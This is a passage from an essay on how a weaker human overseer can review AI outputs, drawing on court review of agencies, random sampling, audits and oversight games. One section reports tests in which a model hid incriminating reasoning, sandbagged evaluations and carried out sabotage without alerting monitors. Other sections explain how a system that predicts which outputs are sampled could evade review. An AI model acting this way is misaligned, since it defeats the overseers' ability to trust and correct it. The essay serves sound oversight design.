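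### An omission the judges could see

Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.*, set out the U.S. Supreme Court's usual test for whether an agency's decision is arbitrary. The agency must examine the relevant data and connect its findings to its choice. Its decision is normally arbitrary if it relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view. The legal scholar Pierce (2026) calls this test a demanding version of the duty to give reasons.

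The case concerned a 1977 rule that new cars must protect people automatically, with either airbags or seat belts that fastened themselves. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and people could easily detach most of these belts permanently. The highway safety agency concluded that the rule might achieve very little and withdrew it. But it had never discussed requiring airbags, which it still thought worked.

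All nine justices found this omission unacceptable. They could compare the decision with the agency's own statements without knowing anything about crash engineering. The manufacturers' lawyers suggested reasons for rejecting airbags, such as problems in small cars, but the Court refused to consider any that the agency itself had not given. It sent the decision back to the agency instead of ordering airbags. According to the Department of Justice, the government then adopted a new rule that required automatic protection in all new cars after a four-year phase-in starting in September 1986.

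The justices could see the omission because airbags were already in the existing rule. White explained that agencies need not discuss every possible alternative. Suppose several patients told interviewers that they had bought ice from the local shop, but the analysis of the well leaves out ice. The officer can find that omission by searching the interviews, without understanding the statistical model. But if the interviewers never asked about ice, the search will find nothing and the analysis will pass.

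The justices disagreed more when they had to judge how good a reason was. The agency doubted that detachable belts would make many more people wear seat belts. Five justices thought the agency had overlooked inertia, since an automatic belt keeps working once someone reattaches it, while an ordinary belt needs fastening on every trip. The other four found the agency's explanation adequate. An overseer who reviews reasons will probably rule more consistently on missing steps than on weak reasons.

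### A careful account of an uncertain prediction

Three weeks before *State Farm*, the Court upheld a prediction that nobody could test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that radioactive waste would never escape from a sealed repository. Environmental Law Reporter (1983) quoted a critic who read this "zero-release" assumption as a claim that the waste would not affect the human race for at least 250,000 years. The commission acknowledged that water might enter a repository after a geological fault, a meteor strike or human intrusion, but thought this unlikely.

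Justice O'Connor wrote for a unanimous Court in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983) that the commission had considered and disclosed the uncertainties. It had made the assumption for a limited purpose and offset it by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the repository closed. She added that courts must generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

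No party seriously disputed that the waste would probably not leak. But if it does, this kind of review will have missed the error, because an agency can give a full and frank account of a prediction that turns out to be wrong. The difficulty of a question also doesn't show how often the agency gets such questions right. Agencies may be less accurate than usual at the frontiers of science, where judges are least able to notice mistakes. An overseer who defers to an AI system most on the hardest questions needs separate evidence that the system is reliable on them.

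In the well case, a laboratory might have swapped the labels on two water samples. The AI system could still use every record, answer every objection and reason correctly from the false results. The officer would then open the well because the file was complete, even though the water was contaminated.

### What a complete file is worth

Suppose the officer checks each file for missing records, unanswered objections and gaps in the reasoning. If 5% of right analyses and 50% of wrong ones fail this check, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.05, or 10. If the system is right 90% of the time and both kinds of error are equally bad, that ratio is just high enough to justify setting aside an output that fails. Of 1,000 analyses, 95 would fail, and 50 of those would be wrong. Of the analyses that passed, 94.5% would be right.

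Almost half of the failed analyses reach the right answer, so she should usually send them back, as the Court did in *State Farm*. The system can then add the missing discussion of ice and revise its conclusion if necessary. If it only writes a justification for the answer it already gave, the second file may look better, but the answer is no more likely to be right.

If developers reward a system for files that pass, training can weaken this check, as it weakened the officer's veto. Once 90% of the system's wrong analyses pass, a wrong analysis is only twice as likely to fail as a right one, and 90.5% of the analyses that pass are right, which is hardly better than accepting everything.

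### Questions the overseer should decide herself

Under the *Chevron* decision, courts had to accept an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute, even when the judges would have read it differently. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (Roberts, 2024) ended that rule and required judges to use their own judgment to decide what a statute authorizes. In that case, herring fishermen had objected to paying for observers on their boats because the statute did not clearly let the regulator charge them.

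Even after the decision, federal law requires courts to defer when they review agencies' policymaking and fact-finding, according to the Court's summary, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Supreme Court Overrules Chevron*. In *After Chevron*, the lawyers Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin (2024) cautioned against overstating the change because *Chevron* had applied only to ambiguous statutes. Bolinder (2026) argues that a court must first decide afresh whether the agency acted within its legal authority, and only then ask whether the agency's decision was arbitrary.

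An officer could use the same order, first deciding for herself what "safe" means under the county's rules and whether the system tested for that, and then reviewing the modeling deferentially. The Court based this division on the Constitution and a statute, not on evidence that judges read laws more accurately than agencies do. A very capable system might well read the county's regulations better than the officer. But the people responsible for the town should still choose how much risk it will accept, however large the capability gap becomes.

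### Proposals for decisions made with AI

Judge Schlegel, in *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, argues for fresh review of every part of a decision that a judge reached with AI's help, including findings of fact and rulings on evidence, which appeal courts now review deferentially. He says that nobody can see how an AI system weighed the facts, that its training data may contain hidden biases, and that the usual reasons for deferring to a trial judge may no longer apply. He concedes that the change would add to appeal courts' work and might slow cases down.

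Schlegel asks, "Why would we ever give deference to a bot?" One reason is that the bot may be right more often than its reviewer, in which case fresh review would reduce accuracy as well as take time. The proposal also treats all uses of AI alike. A trial judge who used AI to sort exhibits but heard the witnesses herself still has the advantage that justified deference in *Anderson*.

Another possibility is a rebuttable presumption that the AI system malfunctioned, which would apply when an advanced, opaque system makes consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or vendor could rebut it with evidence. Someone who thinks a hiring system discriminated against her would not have to explain what went wrong inside software she can't inspect. Courts have shifted burdens in a similar way before. *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (Environmental Law Reporter,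 1975) describes a ruling that in effect made the vinyl chloride industry prove that new limits on workers' exposure were unattainable.

As systems improve, an overseer who applies the presumption withholds more right outputs for each wrong one she stops. Suppose she withholds every output until the developer rebuts the presumption, and developers do so for 80% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones. If the system is right 95% of the time, she stops 40 wrong outputs in every 1,000 and withholds 190 right ones, which is worthwhile if a false acceptance does at least 4.75 times as much harm as a false rejection. If the system is right 99% of the time, she stops 8 and withholds 198, so a false acceptance has to do about 25 times as much harm.

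The result also depends on what counts as a rebuttal. If a plausible explanation is enough, a capable system can write one for almost any output, so the presumption will achieve very little. To prevent this, developers would have to offer evidence that is harder to produce for a bad system than for a good one, such as the results of a demanding test.

Caputo's proposal for government agencies relies on such tests. An agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system it used to make decisions, recording the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Courts would defer if the agency had audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, an approach he calls "deference to audit". If an update in effect changed the rule the system applied, the agency would have to repeat the required legal process.

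He hopes this would take fewer resources than the present system, in which agencies defend each decision with an ever larger file. The EPA's recent change to a single limit on fine-particle pollution took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page preamble. One audit could support many decisions, so the resources needed for oversight could grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

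Unlike the other proposals, an audit can also estimate p, the system's accuracy. Fresh review doesn't use the system's record, and a presumption of malfunction treats it as bad until someone shows otherwise. But an audit describes a class of cases, and a system that passes will still get some of them wrong. A person harmed by one of those errors needs a way to show that her case differs from the ones the auditors tested, or that the output contains a specific mistake. The proposals would therefore work better together. An overseer could presume malfunction until a system passes an audit, defer on the kinds of case the audit covered, and keep fresh review for questions she can answer at least as well as the system.

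Audit-based deference assumes that the auditors can recognize a right answer, which is difficult for a weaker overseer. If auditors score only whether the files look complete, they will approve the analysis with the swapped water samples.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

In *State Farm*, the Court would uphold the agency's decision only for the reasons the agency had given. Officials may also have private motives, but their official reasons come with a record that other people helped make, including outside studies, dated drafts and objections from the companies they regulate. An AI system can write its reasons and much of its record in a few minutes. If the officer rejects one explanation, the system can produce another just as quickly, and possibly neither describes what led to the answer.

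Overseers have hoped to learn more about how a model actually reaches its answer by reading its chain of thought, the text that many models write before they answer. In March 2026 OpenAI published tests of whether models could manipulate this text. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 13 models attempted more than 13,000 tasks with instructions such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters in their reasoning. The models mostly failed to follow these instructions, which suggested that they could not easily hide misconduct in their reasoning either.

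That evidence weakened within six months. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The news site Forkast puts the control scores at 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying he was "deeply worried by the trend".

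OpenAI cautions that these results come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring. In its other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions, and OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card as defining monitorability by how much incriminating information about misbehavior the chain of thought contains. An honest mistake about the well would leave nothing incriminating, so a low score does not mean that Astra's ordinary explanations are false.

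The results make a clean chain of thought weaker evidence of good conduct. If misconduct left a visible trace 90% of the time and good conduct never did, finding no trace would cut the odds of misconduct to a tenth of what they were. If misconduct left a trace only half the time, finding none would halve the odds. These rates are invented, but they show why an audit that relied on reading Sol's reasoning should not carry over to Astra. Caputo's trigger depends on whether an update changes the rule a system applies, so it might miss a change that only makes the system harder to inspect. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

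The design of future models may add to the problem. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times, so a model can do more work without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

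Stated reasons are still useful when the officer can check them as arguments. If the analysis claims that the county repaired the pump before anyone fell ill, she can compare the maintenance log with the patient records. The claim's value as evidence about the well doesn't depend on whether the system used it to reach the answer. Faithfulness matters when the system describes its own work, for example by claiming that it considered every other source of infection or excluded twelve patients because their records were incomplete. To check those claims, she needs evidence that the system did not write, such as a log from separate software showing which files the system opened and which calculations it ran.

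Unlike a court reviewing an agency, she can also rerun the decision with one fact changed. If the system says its conclusion depends on the date of the pump repair, she can move that date to after the outbreak in a copy of the file and ask for a new analysis. If the conclusion stays the same but the explanation switches to another reason, the date probably mattered less than the system claimed. She doesn't need to know statistics to run this test, but a system that recognized the altered file as a test could change its answer to match its earlier explanation.

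## Fresh review of a random sample

An audit like the one Caputo proposes measures a system's accuracy on cases the auditors chose. An overseer can keep that measurement current by accepting most outputs and reviewing a random few afresh. Suppose the county now receives 3,000 analyses of wells a year. The officer accepts them by default, but each month she draws 25 at random and has someone who hasn't seen the system's answers redo them from the original records. If the sample contains too many errors, she stops accepting analyses until she knows what went wrong.

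Fresh review of a random sample corrects few errors directly, since reviewing one output in ten will catch at most about a tenth of them. It is mainly useful for estimating p, the probability that an output is right, which determines how strong an objection must be before the overseer acts on it.

Sampling can also make a weak overseer's review stronger. With 1,000 hours a year, the officer could spend 20 minutes on each of the 3,000 analyses or more than three hours on each of 300. She could also spend the money on a few specialists whose ability is closer to the system's than hers is.

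She should decide before sampling how many errors she will allow. In the earlier example where a false acceptance was 20 times as bad as a false rejection, the error rate had to be below about 4.8%. She could establish that with 95% confidence from a sample of 62 outputs with no errors, or 98 with one error. If she kept drawing outputs until the results looked good, she would pass bad systems more than 5% of the time.

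### Random selection that the system can't predict

If the officer reviews whichever analyses look odd, she will learn the error rate only for those analyses. She can still check them more often than the rest if she weights the results by each group's share of all analyses. Suppose 10% of analyses look odd, and she reviews 150 of them and 150 of the rest. She finds 15 errors in the odd-looking group and 3 in the other. Her sample has an error rate of 18 in 300, or 6%, but the estimate for all analyses is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%, or 2.8%.

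The system must also be unable to identify which outputs she will review. Suppose it is wrong on 1% of the outputs it identifies as due for review and 10% of the others. If it correctly identified the 300 analyses she would review, she would find about three errors and conclude that it was 99% accurate, while about 270 of the other 2,700 were wrong. She should therefore store all the analyses somewhere the system can't alter them, and only then draw the sample. For the same reason, the verifier in the matrix example tossed her coins after receiving the table.

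The estimate still holds if the system knows that she samples one output in ten. If it takes more care, it has to do so with every output, because any of them might be in the sample. But a system with its own aims might accept a one-in-ten chance of discovery to give a wrong answer that mattered enough to it. It might also behave well only until the sampling stopped. Special test cases are a poor substitute for the sample because a system can recognize them more easily than ordinary outputs selected after it has produced them.

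### What a clean sample shows

If a share r of outputs is wrong, the chance that n random outputs contain no errors is (1 − r)^n. With r at 1% and n at 300, that chance is 4.9%, and it is smaller for any higher r. So if a reviewer finds no errors in 300 random outputs, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the bound for a sample with no errors is 3 divided by the sample size.

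That calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every error in the sample. If she catches only half, an error rate of 2% looks to her like 1%, and the bound doubles:

| Outputs reviewed, no errors found | Reviewer catches all errors | Catches half | Catches one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 30% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

A reviewer who catches one error in ten needs about 3,000 clean outputs to establish what a perfect reviewer could establish with 300.

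### Correcting for the reviewer's mistakes

Reviewers also mark right outputs as wrong. Sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer marks wrong, and specificity is the share of right outputs that she marks right. If she knows both, she can correct the error rate she observes:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The officer from the earlier examples correctly judges 70% of right outputs and 70% of wrong ones. In a sample of 300, she marks 102 outputs wrong, or 34%. The corrected error rate is (0.34 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.04/0.4, or 10%. This fits a sample with 30 wrong outputs, of which she flagged 21, and 270 right ones, of which she wrongly flagged 81.

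Her disagreement was too weak to overturn any single output of a system that is right 90% of the time, but by reviewing many outputs she can still estimate the system's accuracy. With 300 outputs, the 95% margin of error on her estimate is about 13 percentage points either way, so she can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 23%. Because she makes mistakes, she would have to review about 13,500 outputs to get within 2 points, compared with about 860 for a reviewer who made none.

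Small mistakes about her own accuracy matter too. Suppose the system is right 99% of the time and her specificity is 69%. If she enters 70% in the formula, she will estimate an error rate of about 3.5% instead of 1%, however large the sample is. The divisor approaches zero as her sensitivity and specificity approach a total of 100%. When they total exactly 100%, she flags right and wrong outputs equally often, so she can't estimate the error rate from her flags with a sample of any size.

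### Errors outside the estimate

Someone can measure her sensitivity by planting errors, as she did to test her challengers, but only errors of known kinds. Suppose she catches 45 of 50 planted errors and records her sensitivity as 90%. If half of the system's real errors are of a kind no one would recognize, her true sensitivity is 45%, and the real error rate is about twice her estimate.

A larger sample doesn't fix this. She could review 30,000 analyses, find nothing wrong and report an error rate of at most about 0.01%, even if one in ten had an error nobody could see. The share of such errors will probably rise with the capability gap, and training that rewards outputs for passing her reviews would raise it further. She can sometimes find these errors later, when new water samples or new illnesses contradict an analysis she approved. Those results are worth collecting for the whole random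 sample, because people tend to investigate only the wells where somebody fell ill.

A random sample can miss a rare catastrophic error even if the reviewer would recognize it at once. If one analysis in 10,000 contains such an error, a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including one, and she would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Suppose ordinary errors occur in 1% of outputs and do one unit of harm each, while a catastrophic error does 1,000 units. Over 10,000 outputs, ordinary errors would do 100 units of harm and the one catastrophic error would do 1,000. The sample would measure the harm from ordinary errors well but almost certainly miss the catastrophic one. Where one error could be that harmful, she needs a check on every output, such as a bacterial test before any well opens.

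### When output grows faster than review

Overseers who try to review everything may run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal, in June 2025, of doubling each engineer's merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it.

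The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Among the 564 developers active in at least three months, the average number of pull requests per active developer per month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. By then the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with no written comment from a human reviewer roughly quadrupled.

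The usual signs of trouble changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues found that, in the two weeks after an AI-authored change, authors were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. They interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

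Flat revert rates make it unlikely that the new code had many obvious faults that broke things immediately. But a developer reverts a change only after somebody notices the fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo it instead of patching it. An undiscovered security hole causes no revert, and neither does code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, since a lenient reviewer merges more.

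*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives a formula that shows how an institution's visible error rate can fall while harm grows. If the institution handles V outputs, a share e of them are wrong, and it detects a share d of the errors, then it sees V × e × d errors and misses V × e × (1 − d). Suppose a company merges 1,000 code changes a month, 5% are wrong, and it notices 60% of the errors. It sees 30 errors and misses 20. If volume then triples and busier reviewers notice only 40%, it sees 60 errors and misses 90. The visible error rate has fallen from 3% to 2%, although 5% of changes are still wrong and the company now misses more than four times as many errors.

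The company could find out more by having experienced developers examine a random sample of merged changes every month, always spending the same amount of time on each change. A revert rate depends on how closely people happen to be looking, whereas this review would keep the level of scrutiny roughly constant.

*On Autopilot?*, a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests made jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. Developers with little ownership of the code got such pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

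### Auditing whether anyone understands the work

AI companies increasingly use AI to do their own research, so they face this problem in work that shapes the next system. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose sampling that work and testing the people responsible for it. An auditor picks a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to a model's training, and calls the people who directed it to a meeting at short notice. There they must explain the work without help from AI. The meeting lasts perhaps ninety minutes and resembles a thesis defense.

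For each important part, somebody must be able to explain the design, how the code behaves and why the team made its choices, though no one person has to know everything. Nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry knows. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team understands it. After repeated failures, the team would lose its authority to release anything.

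The number of audits needed is calculated the same way as the size of the clean sample. If people fail to understand a quarter of contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. If all 17 audits pass, the failure rate could still be as high as about 16%, at 95% confidence. Auditors can also select work that looks risky, and Bodkin and colleagues recommend reporting those results separately from the random ones.

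A comprehension audit tests whether a team understands the work well enough for its approval to mean anything. This is different from measuring p, because a team can understand an experiment thoroughly and still draw the wrong conclusion, and an AI system can be right about something nobody on the team can explain. As the capability gap grows, teams will probably fail the audit more often, and the company would then have to slow down or find another basis for accepting the work.

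Nobody has tried these audits yet. The auditors would need expert knowledge, long access to a company's code, and enough independence to report a failure that delays a release. A team might also cram for an audit, although short notice and unplanned follow-up questions should make that harder.

### Limiting what reaches the reviewer

Another response is to slow the flow of work into review. Naito starts from the constraint that the number of submissions times the hours each one needs must not exceed the hours reviewers have. If that load grows by 30% a year, doubling the available hours once postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Cutting the time for each item can weaken review. Naito cites research finding that patent examiners with fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and that these patents were less valid on average.

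Under Naito's proposal, software would estimate each submission's load by counting features such as pages, claims and references, without judging whether the content was right. The institution would cap its weekly review hours. People who exceeded their allowance or sent unusually heavy submissions would have to verify their identity and spend their own time waiting for each extra one. Waiting is meant to deter mass submission without letting rich submitters buy their way through.

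With the cap, reviewers never have to rush, but the backlog can still grow. A slow answer about a well can be as harmful as a wrong one. In simulations with assumed values, the design postponed overload by a median of three years. That advantage disappeared in most runs if submitters learned to get around the scoring within about six years. Naito intends the design for places such as patent offices and courts, where anyone may submit. A company that runs its own AI system can limit submissions by asking the system for less.

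Sampling avoids part of the problem, because the sample needed for a given bound on the error rate doesn't grow with the volume of output. A sample of 300 with no errors supports the same 1% bound whether the system produces 3,000 outputs or 3 million. But 1% of 3 million is 30,000 wrong outputs, so an error rate that was tolerable at the lower volume may not be at the higher one.

### Deciding where to spend review

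An overseer who reviews outputs to correct them, and not only to estimate p, also has to decide which ones to review. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo 2026) derives a rule that puts the most AI work under review on tasks where the system is right about 75% of the time. Below that level, reviewers redo too much of the work, and close to 100% they rarely find anything to correct. The exact peak depends on the assumption that the cost of oversight rises with the square of the amount of oversight. The basic rule also has no term for how much harm an error does, so an overseer who followed it might neglect a reliable system whose rare mistakes could kill people.

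Azevedo's account of "masking" is more broadly useful. Suppose a system is right two-thirds of the time and a reviewer corrects 70% of its errors. The finished work is then right 90% of the time, and someone who saw only that figure might give the system more freedom and the reviewer less time. A sample meant to estimate p must therefore contain the system's original outputs, before correction.

A related formula gives the share of outputs she must review to reach a quality target:

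(target accuracy − system's accuracy) / (system's error rate × share of errors she corrects)

If a system is right 55% of the time and the target is 80%, a reviewer who corrects 65% of its errors has to review 85% of the outputs. A better system doesn't necessarily make this easier for a weak reviewer. If the system is right 90% of the time and the target is 95%, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors has to review everything, and one who corrects fewer can't reach the target. The formula assumes that the reviewer never changes a right answer to a wrong one. Azevedo tested the theory mostly in simulations.

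### Letting the system choose when to ask

The officer could also rely on the system to flag the cases that need attention. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game between the system and a human. At each step, the system has a proposed action and chooses either to "play", and go ahead with it, or to "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses to trust or to oversee. She can change the action or shut the system down only if it asks and she oversees. If it plays, the action goes ahead whatever she chose.

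Their main guarantee is that if a system benefits from switching from asking to playing in some situation, the switch doesn't make the human worse off. The guarantee holds under two conditions. The game must be a Markov potential game, in which one shared function tracks exactly how much either player gains or loses by changing its own behavior. The human must also lose no separate benefit when the system stops asking, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption. This assumption might fail for an officer who learned things from the system's questions that helped her elsewhere.

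The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the players the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. The guarantee then follows almost by definition, because anything that benefits one player benefits the other equally. But an overseer may doubt that the system shares her reward, since training could have left it with a hidden goal, whatever its designers specified. A weaker result allows the players' values to differ by up to δ, but then the human is sure to gain only from a switch that benefits the system by more than 2δ.

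In one experiment, a simulated agent had learned a route across a grid before the researchers put lava in its way. The simulated human could recognize lava but didn't know where the agent was going, and corrected it by picking a safe move at random. After training together, the two reached the goal without touching lava, and each intervened on about 28% of steps. So the human could be much worse than the agent at the task, as long as she could recognize danger.

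The researchers then trained two language models, one of them playing the human, on vaguely worded office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The system asked at 99.4% of the steps that the researchers had marked as risky and at 3.9% of the safe steps. Nobody has yet tested this with real people as overseers, and outside an experiment nobody marks the risky steps in advance.

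The cases a system brings to its overseer are not a random sample of its work, so she can learn little from them about the actions it took without asking. To check its judgment, she can review a random sample of those actions. If she examines 300 and finds none that it should have brought to her, the true share of such actions is probably below 1%, counting only the dangers she can recognize.
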